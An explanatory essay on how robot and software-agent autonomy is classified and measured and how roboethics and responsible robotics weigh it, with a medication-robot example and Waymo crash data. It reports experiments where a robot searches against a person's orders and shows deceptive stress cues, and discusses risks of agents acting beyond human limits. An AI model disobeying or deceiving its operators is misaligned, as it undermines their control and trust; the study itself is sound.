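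The car industry's standard, SAE J3016, has six levels, from 0 to 5. The level depends on what the driver must still do and where the system can work. Up to level 2, the driver must supervise constantly. At level 3, the driver may stop supervising but must take over when prompted. At level 4, the car doesn't need the driver to take over within the conditions its makers designed it for, and at level 5 it can drive in any conditions. As Gyagenda and Roth point out, the manufacturer assigns the level, and two cars at the same level may perform very differently.

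Surgical robotics has a similar scale, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017. Its six levels are no autonomy, robot assistance, task autonomy, conditional autonomy, high autonomy and full autonomy. A robot with task autonomy can do one step, such as stitching, after the surgeon starts it. A robot with conditional autonomy proposes plans and follows the one that the surgeon selects or approves.

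Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) extended the approach to software agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. Their five levels of autonomy describe the user's role, from lowest to highest: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work throughout, while an observer can only watch or stop it. The paper treats the level as a design choice separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can therefore have a low level of autonomy if its designers want a person to approve each step.

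### A medication robot on three scales

Reinmund and colleagues describe a care robot that helps older people manage their medication. Some residents need only a spoken reminder at set times. For a resident with dementia, the robot may have to move around the home and do more, which they count as a higher level of autonomy. Suppose one robot does two such jobs in the same flat, with these invented details:

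- *Reminder.* At 8:00 the robot plays a message that it is time for the morning tablet. A pharmacist entered the timetable. Nobody supervises the robot, and it sends no report.
- *Missed dose.* If the tablet is still in its box at 8:30, the robot searches the flat for the resident, works out whether it is too late for the dose and proposes a course of action to a nurse by phone. If the nurse approves, the robot brings the tablet.

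| Scale | Reminder | Missed dose | Which rates higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 10, since it acts without asking or telling anyone | Level 5, since it acts if the nurse approves | Reminder |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | The robot reads the clock and plays the message; it has nothing to analyse, and the pharmacist selected the action | The robot gathers and analyses information and carries out the action; the nurse has the last word on selecting it | Missed dose, on analysis |
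| ALFUS | Simple mission, simple environment, no human interaction | Harder mission, harder environment, more human interaction | Depends on the weight of each axis |

The ratings disagree for two reasons. First, the 1978 scale does not account for how difficult a system's decisions are. A talking alarm clock reaches level 10 because it needs no human input while running, although it has almost nothing to decide. Second, the scales differ in how they count decisions that people made beforehand. The pharmacist chose the reminder time in advance, whereas the nurse decides whether a late tablet is safe while the robot is running. A scale that measures who intervenes during operation therefore counts only the nurse's decision.

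Gyagenda and Roth avoid part of this problem by defining a system as autonomous only if it selects an intermediate goal or a course of action. The reminder does neither, so it would not count as autonomous. On their chart, which runs from level 0 to level 9, the missed-dose job would be at level 3, where the system proposes a course of action and an operator approves or changes it before the system carries it out.

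A rating can also change while the robot's sensors, software and skill stay the same. If the care home lets the robot bring late tablets without approval and tell the nurse afterwards, the job moves from level 5 to level 7 on the 1978 scale only because the home has given the robot more permission.

### One ladder or several dimensions

Critics object that single ladders assume each gain in machine control means an equal loss of human control. According to Reinmund and colleagues, Bradshaw and colleagues argue that a more autonomous system does not necessarily need less human control. Introducing such a system tends to create new and demanding work for its operators. The nurse in the example used to hand over tablets in person, but she must now judge from a message on her phone whether a late dose is safe for someone she cannot see.

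Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who studies how people use machines, replaced the single scale from human control to automation with two separate dimensions, and argued that a system can score high on both. A modern camera, for example, sets its focus and exposure many times a second, but the photographer still decides what to photograph and can override any setting. On a single scale, the camera would fall somewhere in the middle, alongside a device that automates little and gives its user little control.

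For a single decision at a single moment, there is a trade-off between automation and human control. If the robot may not bring the tablet until the nurse agrees, it cannot also decide alone. Shneiderman's point applies to whole machines, which make many decisions, so a designer can automate some and give people better control over others. A ladder of autonomy levels can therefore describe one decision reasonably well, but it describes a whole machine poorly.

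Defenders of numbered scales of autonomy point to their use in standards and law. People who write rules have to specify when a duty begins, and they can tie it to a numbered level. Drivers, for example, need to know whether to watch the road, and they can't tell from a chart of several dimensions unless someone turns it into a threshold. Who makes the decisions also matters to regulators. Jiang, Salcudean and Navab (2023), in *Robotic Ultrasound Imaging*, note that remotely operated ultrasound robots are easier to certify for clinical use than autonomous ones, because experts make all the diagnostic decisions and choose the scan path.

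This defence works only if people can apply the levels consistently. Gyagenda and Roth report an earlier test of ten frameworks on six unmanned aircraft. Only four frameworks could classify all six aircraft, and only one did so without ambiguity. Even that one could not distinguish aircraft that could work unsupervised from those that needed supervision or were flown remotely by a pilot. The case for levels is stronger when a standard covers one kind of machine doing one job, as SAE's does, than when a general scale has to cover all machines and jobs.

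### Six forms of robot autonomy

Researchers who study how people interact with robots often use "autonomy" without saying which dimension they mean. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) reviewed 500 papers from four publication venues in that field. In 238 of them, "autonomous" was only a label for the robot. Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and the rest used the word only for people or for earlier research. The review distinguished six forms of autonomy, based on those definitions and on writing about human autonomy. The number of papers using each form follows in brackets, and some papers used more than one.

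- *Operational autonomy* (178) is the degree to which the human operator stays out of things while the robot runs. This is narrower than a capacity to sense, decide and act, because a robot that wanders at random also has it.
- *Shared autonomy* (49) is the degree to which operator and robot both contribute intentionally.
- *Cognitive autonomy* (34) is the degree to which the robot reasons, makes decisions or learns.
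- *Non-deterministic autonomy* (18) is the degree to which nobody specified the robot's behaviour before it began to run.
- *Physical autonomy* (4) is the degree to which the robot takes physical action, which depends on its freedom to move and its energy supply.
- *Intentional autonomy* (3) is the degree to which the robot works towards a goal that it represents internally.

Kim and colleagues do not assume that the operator's and the robot's shares add up to 100 per cent. A swarm of drones can actively pursue goals while an operator is closely involved, whereas a remotely operated robot does little without its operator. Both have low operational autonomy, and they differ only in intentional autonomy. This distinction may also explain why people's trust in a robot rose with its autonomy in one study and fell in another. Kim and colleagues think the first study varied how often people intervened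 and the second varied the robot's cognitive abilities.

Non-deterministic autonomy is the form closest to adaptiveness. It covers reacting to new circumstances as well as learning, since in both cases the robot's behaviour depends on what happens during use. The name is slightly misleading, because a hospital robot that plans its own route has a good deal of this autonomy even if its planner always computes the same route from the same map. Kim and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to measure it. They consider using the number of "if" statements in the code, the variety of environments the robot may meet, or the sophistication of its action selection. With each of these measures, the program would still determine what the robot did in a given situation.

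How autonomous a robot seems to people is easier to measure than how autonomous it is. *Toward RAPS* (Silva, Smith and colleagues, 2024) presents a questionnaire of 15 statements about a robot's ability to sense, plan, act, pursue goals and do without external control. People rate each statement from 1 to 7. The researchers tested it on 76 participants who played a game with a remote robot that collected resources for them. In one version the robot asked which of three resources to collect next, in another it asked for approval of its choice, and in another it only announced its choice.

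Average ratings rose from 4.10 when the robot asked an open question to 4.43 when it sought approval and 4.86 when it made an announcement. The robot could have chosen for itself in every game, and it asked questions to keep its partner aware of the task. The ratings partly reflected a real difference, since participants had more say when the robot asked. But people also thought a robot that asked more was less able to plan and act, although its abilities were the same. The nurse could likewise underrate the care robot's abilities if its designers made it ask about doses it was able to judge.

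### Measuring a robot at work

Some measures of autonomy have units, unlike ranks. A simple one is how often people have to help the robot. California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, the occasions when a car stops driving itself. Researchers have also measured how long an operator can leave a robot unattended and how much data the operator sends it.

Message counts and disengagement rates are easy to misread. A count of messages gives equal weight to a command to turn slightly left and a command to abandon the mission. Gyagenda and Roth point out that a company can lower its disengagement rate by choosing easy routes, good weather and quiet times of day. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

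Their own framework gives a robot a *level* and a *degree* of autonomy. An assessor lists the capabilities that a task needs, such as steering and detecting objects, and sets a permitted error and a permitted response time for each. Two ratios then describe how well the robot does:

reliability = permitted error variance ÷ actual error variance

responsiveness = permitted response time ÷ actual response time

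Variance here is the average squared size of the error, so halving the typical error multiplies reliability by four. Both ratios must be at least 1 for every capability, or the robot is not fully autonomous under those conditions. The level records where it passes. At the top level it meets the requirements everywhere it has to work, and at lower levels only in some places. The degree combines the ratios for all *n* capabilities:

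degree = *n*² ÷ the sum of 1 ÷ (reliability × responsiveness)

Gyagenda and Roth apply this to two invented cars with seven capabilities each. On motorways, car A is allowed to be off its heading by up to 1.5 degrees but is off by at most 1 degree, which gives a reliability of 1.5² = 2.25. It updates its steering 200 times a second but needs only 150, which gives a responsiveness of 1.33. Multiplying the two gives 3. A car that just met every requirement would have a degree of 7.

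On motorways, car A has a degree of autonomy of 27.5 and car B has 23.5. In towns, where the limits are tighter, A fails because its position and heading errors are too large, while B passes with a degree of 19.2. B therefore has the higher level of autonomy, although A has the higher degree on motorways. A taxi firm that works in both places should prefer B, because A's greater precision on motorways doesn't make up for its failure in towns.

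The framework is a clear way to state what a robot must do before anyone lets it work alone, but two of its claims are weaker. Gyagenda and Roth say that it resists Goodhart's law, but they allow the manufacturer to set the permitted error. A manufacturer that doubled this error would quadruple its reliability score without changing the car, so the protection depends on a regulator setting the limits. The degree also measures precision and speed, which are not obviously part of autonomy. A driverless metro train that makes no choices would score very well if it stopped within a centimetre of its mark.

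### A measure based on information

Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, proposed a measure that does not mention tasks or operators. It needs only a record of the states of a system and of its environment. Their idea was that a system is autonomous to the extent that its own previous state helps to predict its present state, once we know what its environment has been doing. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, gives the formula as

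*A* = *H*(*V*ₜ | *E*ₜ₋₁, …, *E*ₜ₋ₘ) − *H*(*V*ₜ | *V*ₜ₋₁, *E*ₜ₋₁, …, *E*ₜ₋ₘ)

Here *V*ₜ is the system's state at time *t*, and the *E* terms are the last *m* states of the environment. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit before we look and 0 once we know it. The formula takes the uncertainty about the system for an observer who has seen only the environment, and subtracts the uncertainty that remains when the observer also knows the system's previous state.

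A clock with two states, "tick" and "tock", switches at every step, and a coin toss decides its starting state. The environment carries no information about the clock's state, so an observer who has seen only the environment has 1 bit of uncertainty about it. An observer who also knows the previous state has none, because the states alternate. The clock's autonomy score is the difference, 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the maximum for a device with two states.

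A device that copies a light's state from one step earlier scores 0 bits. Anyone who has watched the light already knows the device's state, so both terms are 0.

It seems right that the clock scores higher than the copier, since the clock runs by itself and the copier follows something else. But the clock never learns, and nothing in its surroundings changes what it does, so a device can get the maximum score without adapting at all. The score also depends on what the observer knows. If the clock always started on "tick", an observer who knew the time would have no uncertainty to remove, and the same mechanism would score 0.

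A simpler measure leaves out the environment and counts only how much information a system's previous state gives about its present one. But if the light alternates between on and off, the copier does too, and its previous state perfectly predicts its present one. The copier would then score 1 bit, the same as the clock, even though its regularity comes from the light. Bertschinger and colleagues recommend the simpler measure only when the system has full control over its environment.

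Bertschinger and colleagues also identify a case that their formula does not settle. Suppose a lamp changes state whenever someone presses its switch, and people press it at random on half of all steps. To predict the lamp's next state, we need to know both its previous state and whether someone has just pressed the switch, because neither helps alone. The formula gives the lamp 1 bit of autonomy, which attributes the result entirely to the lamp. Bertschinger and colleagues accept that in such cases we cannot attribute the result to the system or the environment alone. This problem often arises with robots, because their next action depends jointly on what they have stored and what they encounter.

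The neuroscientist Anil Seth developed a rival measure from Granger causality, a statistical method that began in economics. One series of measurements "Granger-causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other. Seth (2007), in *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, applied the test to a system's own past. A system is autonomous if its past states improve predictions of its future, compared with predictions from external variables alone. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, express Granger causality as the logarithm of a ratio of error variances. In the case of autonomy, this becomes

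G-autonomy = ln(error variance without the system's past ÷ error variance with it)

If adding a robot's own past cuts the error variance from 4 to 1, the robot scores ln 4, or about 1.39. If the variance doesn't change, the robot scores ln 1, or 0.

Barrett and colleagues show that, for data that follow a bell curve, Granger causality is exactly twice the corresponding information measure. The same algebra applies to a system's own past, so Seth's measure and Bertschinger's should rank such systems in the same order if both use the same length of history. The two measures can differ on other data because the Granger method fits straight-line relationships.

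| Device | Own past only (bits) | Own past, given the environment (bits) | G-autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1 | 1 | No upper limit |
| Copier of an alternating light | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp with random presses | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A perfect clock's G-autonomy has no upper limit because its past behaviour predicts its next state without error, so the formula divides by zero. A clock that misses one tick in a hundred scores about 3.2. The copier's score of 0 also assumes a few random copying errors. The lamp scores 0 because no linear rule can represent "change if someone presses", so its past appears useless for prediction. In all three columns, the clock ranks first or ties for first, but the results for both the copier and the lamp vary.

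### Which measures reward adaptiveness

Whether a more adaptive robot gets a higher score depends on the measure and on the kind of adaptiveness.

| Measure | Reacting | Learning | Choosing its own goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, SAE, surgical levels, user roles | Only if people then step back | Only if people then step back | Only if people then step back |
| ALFUS | Indirectly, by coping with harder environments | Indirectly, in the same way | No credit |
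| Non-deterministic autonomy (Kim and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Degree of autonomy (Gyagenda and Roth) | Only through accuracy and speed | Only through accuracy and speed | No credit |
| Information measure (Bertschinger and colleagues) | None for a pure reaction | If the system stores what it learned | If the system stores the goal |

When autonomy is measured on the ladders, the claim that it grows with adaptiveness is only an empirical claim that people can be less involved when robots adapt. For non-deterministic autonomy, the claim is nearly true by definition, because nobody has fully specified in advance how a robot that adapts during use will behave.

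Learning raises the information measure only because it leaves something in memory. Bertschinger (2009), in a summary for the Max Planck Society, reported a close relationship between autonomy and memory. Granger autonomy can also rise with adaptation. In *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), evolution increased it in simulated predators, although they adapted over generations rather than learning individually. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) introduced an algorithm for calculating information-based autonomy in agents that learn from reward.

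Albantakis compared the measures on simulated agents that had evolved to follow a path. Each agent had a network with at most four internal units, and signs along the path indicated left or right turns. In one version of the task, the signs kept the same meaning throughout evolution, while in another their meaning changed at random between trials, so an agent did best if it worked out which sign meant "left" and remembered the answer. She ran evolution 50 times for each version and took one agent from each run. All 50 agents that evolved with fixed meanings completed every path, as did 31 of the 50 that evolved with changing meanings.

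Among the agents that completed every path, the information measure was close to 0 when the signs were fixed and about 1 bit when the signs changed and the agents had to work out what they meant. The clock also scored about 1 bit. Albantakis thinks the agents' bit probably corresponds to the remembered meaning, though an agent could also finish by slower methods that needed no memory. Agents with very different networks scored nearly the same on the same task, so the measure seemed to reflect the task's demands more than how each agent was built.

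## How roboethics and responsible robotics weigh autonomous control

To decide whether a care robot should bring a resident's tablets without a nurse's approval, someone has to weigh the benefits of letting it act alone against what could go wrong, and determine who must prevent harm. Ranking robots by autonomy doesn't settle this. Roboethicists and supporters of responsible robotics have both tried to make such judgments. They agree that autonomous control brings benefits and dangers and that people are responsible for today's robots, but disagree about how much ethics engineers should build into a robot and how detailed people's duties should be.

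### The roboethics roadmap

Roboethicists drew up their first long list of robots' benefits and dangers after a workshop in Genoa in early 2006. The *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) arranges the list by type of robot, using contributions from more than 50 scientists and technologists. It covers problems they could foresee within about ten years and sets aside robot consciousness, free will and rights as premature. The main entries for four of the types follow.

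| Type of robot | Benefits | Problems | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | Higher output and quality; people leave dangerous or dehumanising jobs | Lost jobs; technical failures | Retraining and welfare policy |
| Household ("adaptive robot servants") | Better quality of life; more safety | Learning makes behaviour unpredictable; unclear liability; loss of privacy | New safety standards; privacy law; monitoring the mental health of lonely users |
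| Medical and assistive | More precise surgery; more independent lives for patients | Cost; breakdowns that could kill | High reliability; joint committees with bioethicists |
| Military | Fewer lives lost in the army that uses them; unemotional conduct | Inability to cope with complex hostile situations; learning makes behaviour unpredictable; unclear liability | Public debate; compliance with international rules |

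Veruggio expects adaptable humanoid robots to quickly be put to use in many situations, and considers the ability to learn a fundamental aspect of a robot. But a robot that learns from the effects of its own actions can behave in ways its designers cannot predict, and Veruggio links this unpredictability directly to increasing autonomy.

His main safeguard is to let operators limit a robot's autonomy when they have no guarantee that it will behave correctly. He also recommends a recorder like an aircraft's black box, an identification number for every robot, and keys that prevent illegal use. A care home could apply the first safeguard by letting its robot bring routine tablets on its own but making it ask a nurse about late ones.

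It is hard to decide when to impose the limit. Nobody can guarantee how a learning robot will behave in a crowded home, so on a strict reading the limit would always apply. On a looser reading, the operator must notice when the robot is about to go wrong, which is hard if its behaviour is unpredictable. Veruggio gives no threshold. He also recommends the precautionary principle, under which people should guard against a serious threat before science has fully established its causes, but adds that precaution should not paralyse research. Both pieces of advice are reasonable, but an engineer could use them to justify either releasing a robot or testing it for another year.

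### Robots as parts of a larger system

The roadmap concentrates on people's conduct. In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, Asaro (2006) argued for a wider view that also includes the ethical systems built into robots and how people treat robots. He regards all three as aspects of the single problem of how to distribute responsibility in a *socio-technical system*, the people and machines that together produce a result.

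His example is a system that drives a car. He thinks it needs no theory of ethics, because if it obeys the traffic laws and its designers have done their work well, nobody should get hurt. Its designers have taken over a responsibility that used to belong to the driver. If a passenger uses the car to take a fugitive across a state border, the system has no information about the law being broken, and we would not blame it for the offence. To find who is responsible, we have to look at the people who design, make and use the system.

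Asaro also proposes a scale of moral agency, which we should not confuse with a scale of operational autonomy:

- An *amoral* robot is an extension of the person who uses it, like a gun or a car.
- A robot with *moral significance* makes choices that matter morally, even if it makes them by rolling dice.
- A robot with *moral intelligence* makes such choices using values or principles that people have built in.
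- A robot with *dynamic moral intelligence* learns new ethical lessons, or even develops an ethical system of its own.
- A *full moral agent* might also need consciousness, self-awareness or the ability to judge its own ethical system. It would have rights and would be responsible for what it did.

The two scales can diverge, because extra operational autonomy can give a robot more important decisions without making it any better at them. When the care robot only proposes what to do about a late tablet, the nurse makes the choice. If the care home then lets the robot decide alone, it gains moral significance immediately, though its software and moral intelligence stay the same.

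Asaro warns of a strong temptation to treat robots as moral agents too early, which could let people avoid responsibility for what they do through robots. He holds that even when a robot learns ethical rules, the designer of the learning method is still responsible for how well it works. He would start from the law, because courts regularly settle who is liable for a dangerous product while philosophers still disagree about which moral theory is right. This is practical advice for dealing with harm after it happens, but it gives a care home less help in deciding beforehand whether to let its robot act alone.

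### What people read into a moving machine

The temptation Asaro describes may be especially strong with robots because they have bodies. In *The Burden of Embodied Autonomy*, Scheutz and Crowell suggest that people treat an embodied, autonomous robot more like a human than a machine. People infer one another's intentions quickly and automatically from movement, gaze and tone of voice, and a robot that moves about and makes decisions can trigger the same habit, whereas a chess program gives them much less to react to.

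They draw indirect evidence from two experiments in which a person worked with a robot on an imaginary planet. The pair had three minutes to find a place from which the robot could transmit data. In one version, the robot always put obedience first. In the other, the robot could search against the person's orders if the pair had found no suitable place after two minutes. Five people tried both versions. Their average ratings of the robot did not differ significantly between the versions, but individuals differed in which they preferred.

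The other experiment, with 35 participants, tested the robot's voice. As time ran out, the robot warned that its battery was low, and some participants heard its voice become increasingly stressed. After the task, those participants agreed more than before that robots should have their own goals and be "somewhat autonomous". The change in tone made them more willing to accept autonomy, although it gave them no reason to think the robot would use it well.

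These results only weakly support the hypothesis. Five people are too few to show how people in general react to a disobedient robot. In the voice experiment, the main statistical test appears to treat 350 ratings as independent, but each of the 35 participants gave ten. One person's ratings tend to be similar, so the test probably overstates the evidence. Neither experiment compared the robot with a program that had no body, so they can't show that embodiment made a difference. Scheutz and Crowell propose more direct tests, such as checking whether people work differently when a robot is present, as they do when another person is.

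The robot was "stressed" only in the sense that its goals had become urgent, and Scheutz and Crowell accept that such displays of stress are to some extent deceptive. The ethical worry, whatever the statistics show, is that someone who takes the display at face value may trust the robot with decisions it cannot make well.

The proposed remedy is to design robots to behave ethically, using either built-in laws or rules they learn. This could stop robots from exploiting people's reactions, but it might make over-attribution worse, because a robot that explained its moral reasons would seem even more like a person.

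### Rules for the people around the robot

Supporters of responsible robotics have mostly written rules for people. In 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and one for the arts and humanities, convened a group that included Margaret Boden to draft principles of robotics. The principles were published the following year. The group held that humans, not robots, are responsible agents. It described robots as tools and products, and asked designers to make them safe, secure and, as far as practicable, compliant with existing law. It also required that people be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

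Another of the British principles, which covers the problem that Scheutz and Crowell raise, is that designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and should make it clear that a robot is a machine. A care robot that feigned distress to make a lonely resident take a tablet would break this rule, even if the tablet was good for the resident.

The roboticist Robin Murphy and the systems engineer David Woods took a similar approach in *Beyond Asimov* (2009). In Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot may not harm a human, must obey humans unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other laws. To apply these laws, a robot would need to recognise harm in almost any situation, which no robot could do. Murphy and Woods replaced them with three others:

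- People may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and robot meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
- A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles. A hospital robot should stop for a visitor who blocks its path, for example, but should not accept a delivery order from them.
- A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly and without breaking the other two laws.

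The last law requires robots to have some autonomy. If a remote operator loses the connection to a robot at the top of a staircase, the robot should keep itself from rolling down. Murphy and Woods therefore do not treat human control as always safer. They want the robot to deal by itself with what a person is too slow or too far away to handle, and to make it easy for a person to take over the rest.

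Alan Winfield, a roboticist who also helped draft the British principles, extends these duties beyond the robot's working life. He defines responsible robotics as responsible innovation applied to the design, manufacture, operation, repair and recycling of robots, with the aim of bringing the most benefit to society and the least harm to the environment. By this definition, a firm that made its robots impossible to repair could fail in its duties even if the robots never hurt a user.

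### The Dagstuhl roadmap

*A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest recent statement on the subject. It came out of a September 2023 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, and applies the duty to act responsibly to everyone involved with a robot, including those who integrate and maintain it.

They suggest four rights that robots should respect: dignity, autonomy, privacy and safety. Autonomy here means people's autonomy, which they explain as support for acting on one's interests and aspirations, alone or with others. They add four values to promote: trust, fairness, accountability and sustainability. From these they derive requirements that people should be able to find out what a robot is like, why it behaves as it does and what it will probably do next.

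On this account, more autonomy is not always a benefit. Araiza-Illan and colleagues report that workers in warehouses and factories typically prefer robots that follow fixed paths and stop for obstacles, even when the robots can plan their own way round. A robot that takes the same route every day is easier to walk past while carrying a heavy box. But the researchers do not think designers should always make robots as predictable as possible, because people in a public place could abuse a robot if they knew exactly how it would react.

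Sometimes it matters more to know when a robot will fail than to make it fail less often. Araiza-Illan and colleagues compare two systems that a driverless car might use to work out where it is. One works well 99 per cent of the time but never detects its own failures, so the car unknowingly relies on a wrong position 1 per cent of the time. The other works well only 90 per cent of the time but detects 99 per cent of its failures. It misleads the car for

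0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

of the time, or 0.1 per cent, a tenth as often. They note that the first system would be much more likely to earn a top publication. Their comparison leaves out one cost, because the second system also knows that it is lost for 9.9 per cent of the time. It is safer only if the car can do something safe during those periods, such as slow down, use another sensor or stop out of traffic.

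To support accountability, Araiza-Illan and colleagues divide a robot's life into design and manufacture, preparation for deployment, updates, operation, and maintenance. They recommend that an independent organisation inspect the prototype before deployment, test it under normal and abnormal conditions, and compare its measurements with the specified limits. The organisation should also review the circuit and layout diagrams, software, risk assessment and documentation. An auditor could follow and record these procedures.

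The procedures are most detailed for the prototype, before the robot has had any chance to learn at work, and much less detailed for the later phases. Araiza-Illan and colleagues say that people must be accountable for every change to hardware or software, and point out that a remote update can significantly alter how a vehicle drives. But they provide no equivalent set of checks for a robot that changes by learning during operation.

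Araiza-Illan and colleagues also devote surprisingly little attention to human autonomy, given that they promise in the roadmap's subtitle to promote human agency. Of the eleven rights, values and requirements, it is the only one without its own section. It appears briefly under dignity, where they say that care robots should treat people as vulnerable beings with needs, autonomy and rationality. They do not explain what a designer should do when supporting a person's choices conflicts with keeping that person safe, as when a resident refuses medication.

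The roadmap ends with three tables of unfinished work. One lists 12 urgent gaps, who might fill most of them and estimates of when to expect progress. For example, researchers and standards committees should develop indicators of responsible robotics in the short term, and researchers and users should build testbeds for ethical harms in the medium term. The only urgent gap marked as long term is how to settle conflicts between values, such as the one a care home faces when a resident refuses a tablet.

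Another table lists eight less urgent gaps and who might fill them, but gives no dates. It lists insurers, lawyers, regulators and businesses for cheaper insurance for responsibly made robots, and only engineers for clear specifications for robotic systems. The remaining table lists eight questions with neither dates nor candidates, including how to clarify the "agency, autonomy, and responsibility spectra" for robots. The whole field thus shares the idea that autonomy comes in degrees, but nobody has been assigned to work out what that means for responsibility.

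Most of these assignments are to professions, so no particular body would be at fault if the work were never done. For the reporting of irresponsible incidents, the table lists only means, "legislation, regulation, professionalization", and nobody to carry them out. Araiza-Illan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not cover legal aspects and that most of them work in rich Western countries. Both limits matter because much of the list depends on lawmakers, and the people affected by a robot may live far from its designers.

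### Built-in ethics and human duties

Roboethicists and supporters of responsible robotics do not divide neatly into those who want ethical robots and those who want ethical roboticists. Veruggio's roadmap for roboethics is about people, and he thinks engineers will lack the basis for an artificial ethics until roboethics has taken root in society. Araiza-Illan and colleagues, who support responsible robotics, want robots to behave in ways that everyone affected has reason to accept, and ask AI researchers to work on planning when values interact. Planning of this kind requires a robot to have some priorities in its software.

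Asaro and the British principles disagree more clearly about whether sophisticated built-in ethics could ever change who is responsible. Asaro allows that a robot might one day develop so far that its designers are no longer responsible for its actions, much as parents are not generally responsible for their adult children. The British principles rule this out because they treat every robot as a product for which some person must be legally responsible.

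In *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, a conference paper on the project, Veruggio asks how far building ethics into a robot contradicts giving it autonomy. For operational autonomy, the two are mostly compatible. A care robot with a fixed rule against giving a second dose within four hours can apply the rule at night with no nurse present, and people may be willing to let it work alone because it has the rule. Built-in ethics would contradict personal autonomy, but no robot has personal autonomy.

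The movements also differ in how they put values into practice. Veruggio lists general principles, such as human dignity, informed consent and the sharing of benefits, then gives short recommendations for each type of robot. The principles apply widely, but two firms with very different products could both claim to respect dignity. The Dagstuhl procedures are easier to check, but a robot that should never have been built could still pass every inspection. Araiza-Illan and colleagues partly address this by making designers accountable at the start for why a prototype should be created at all, and where and by whom.

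### Driverless cars as a test case

The strongest claim for autonomous control is that it prevents injuries. Road traffic is a good test of this because cars travel enough miles for researchers to count crashes, and human drivers provide a comparison. Most of the published evidence comes from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and runs driverless taxis in several US cities.

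In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared crashes involving the company's cars over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to the end of January 2025, with crashes involving human drivers. Waymo's crash data came from reports that US regulators require, and its mileage from the company. The human benchmark came from crash records for the same kinds of vehicle, roads and places. The researchers counted crashes in which someone reported an injury, an airbag went off, or someone suffered a suspected serious injury or worse.

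Waymo's rate was lower than the benchmark on all three counts, by a statistically significant margin. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Those with a reported injury were 96 per cent less frequent (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent), and those that set off an airbag were 91 per cent less frequent. The team found no significant increase in any of the 11 crash types it analysed.

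In an earlier paper by the same group (2024), covering 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 2.8 for the human benchmark. That is about 4 such crashes over the whole distance instead of about 20. The difference in crashes reported to the police was proportionally smaller, with 2.1 per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.68 for the benchmark.

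This is good evidence that Waymo's cars injured people less often than human drivers did on average in the places studied. However, it comes from the company's own staff. Outsiders can check the crash reports but have to rely on the company for the mileage. Police records also miss many minor crashes by human drivers, so the researchers had to adjust the benchmark for unreported injuries.

The average human driver is a low standard for some purposes because the average includes drunk and tired drivers, and cars without automatic emergency braking. A comparison with sober, attentive people in new cars would probably show a smaller safety gap. This matters to a city choosing between driverless taxis and taxis with professional drivers, but less to one asking what would happen if residents left their own cars at home.

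The data also say little about deaths. In 2023 about 1.26 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, 56.7 million miles would produce

56.7 × 1.26 ÷ 100 ≈ 0.7

deaths. If the cars were exactly as deadly as average traffic, there would still be about an even chance of no deaths over that distance. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the human one at the time. Serious injuries are a useful guide, but the proportion by which they fall need not match the fall in deaths.

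The comparison also cannot show that safety rises with autonomy, because it compares one highly automated service with human drivers, not more and less autonomous versions of the same car. Waymo also chooses where its cars operate, and its staff can advise a car that gets stuck. The lower crash rate reflects this whole arrangement, which is the kind of socio-technical system that Asaro describes. A firm that removed the driver without limiting where its cars operate or providing staff support could not expect the same result.

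### The case for stopping short of full autonomy

Some researchers accept that limited autonomy has benefits but oppose giving a machine complete control. Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025) that the more control people give an AI agent, the greater the risks to people. They write about software agents, which they rank by how much the AI model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code without limits set by people beforehand.

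Mitchell and colleagues argue that each step up in autonomy removes a point at which someone could notice an error and widens what an error can affect. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked other warning systems and found that the attack was not real. A fully autonomous system might have responded to the first signal. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend agents that remain partly under human control.

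The example works because the people involved had independent evidence and enough time to examine it. A driver who has stopped watching the road and gets two seconds' warning has neither, and making that driver responsible for the final decision might cause more crashes than it prevents. Mitchell and colleagues base their general claim that risk grows with autonomy on how autonomy affects values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, not on measurements. In the Waymo comparison, greater autonomy was associated with a lower risk of injury in one kind of traffic.

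The two findings are compatible because they use "full autonomy" to mean different things. A driverless taxi cannot switch itself to making deliveries or leave its service area, and the company can take it off the road. It is therefore far from fully autonomous by the standard of Mitchell and colleagues. Their case is strongest against removing the limits on what a machine may do, and much weaker against letting it work within those limits without moment-to-moment approval.

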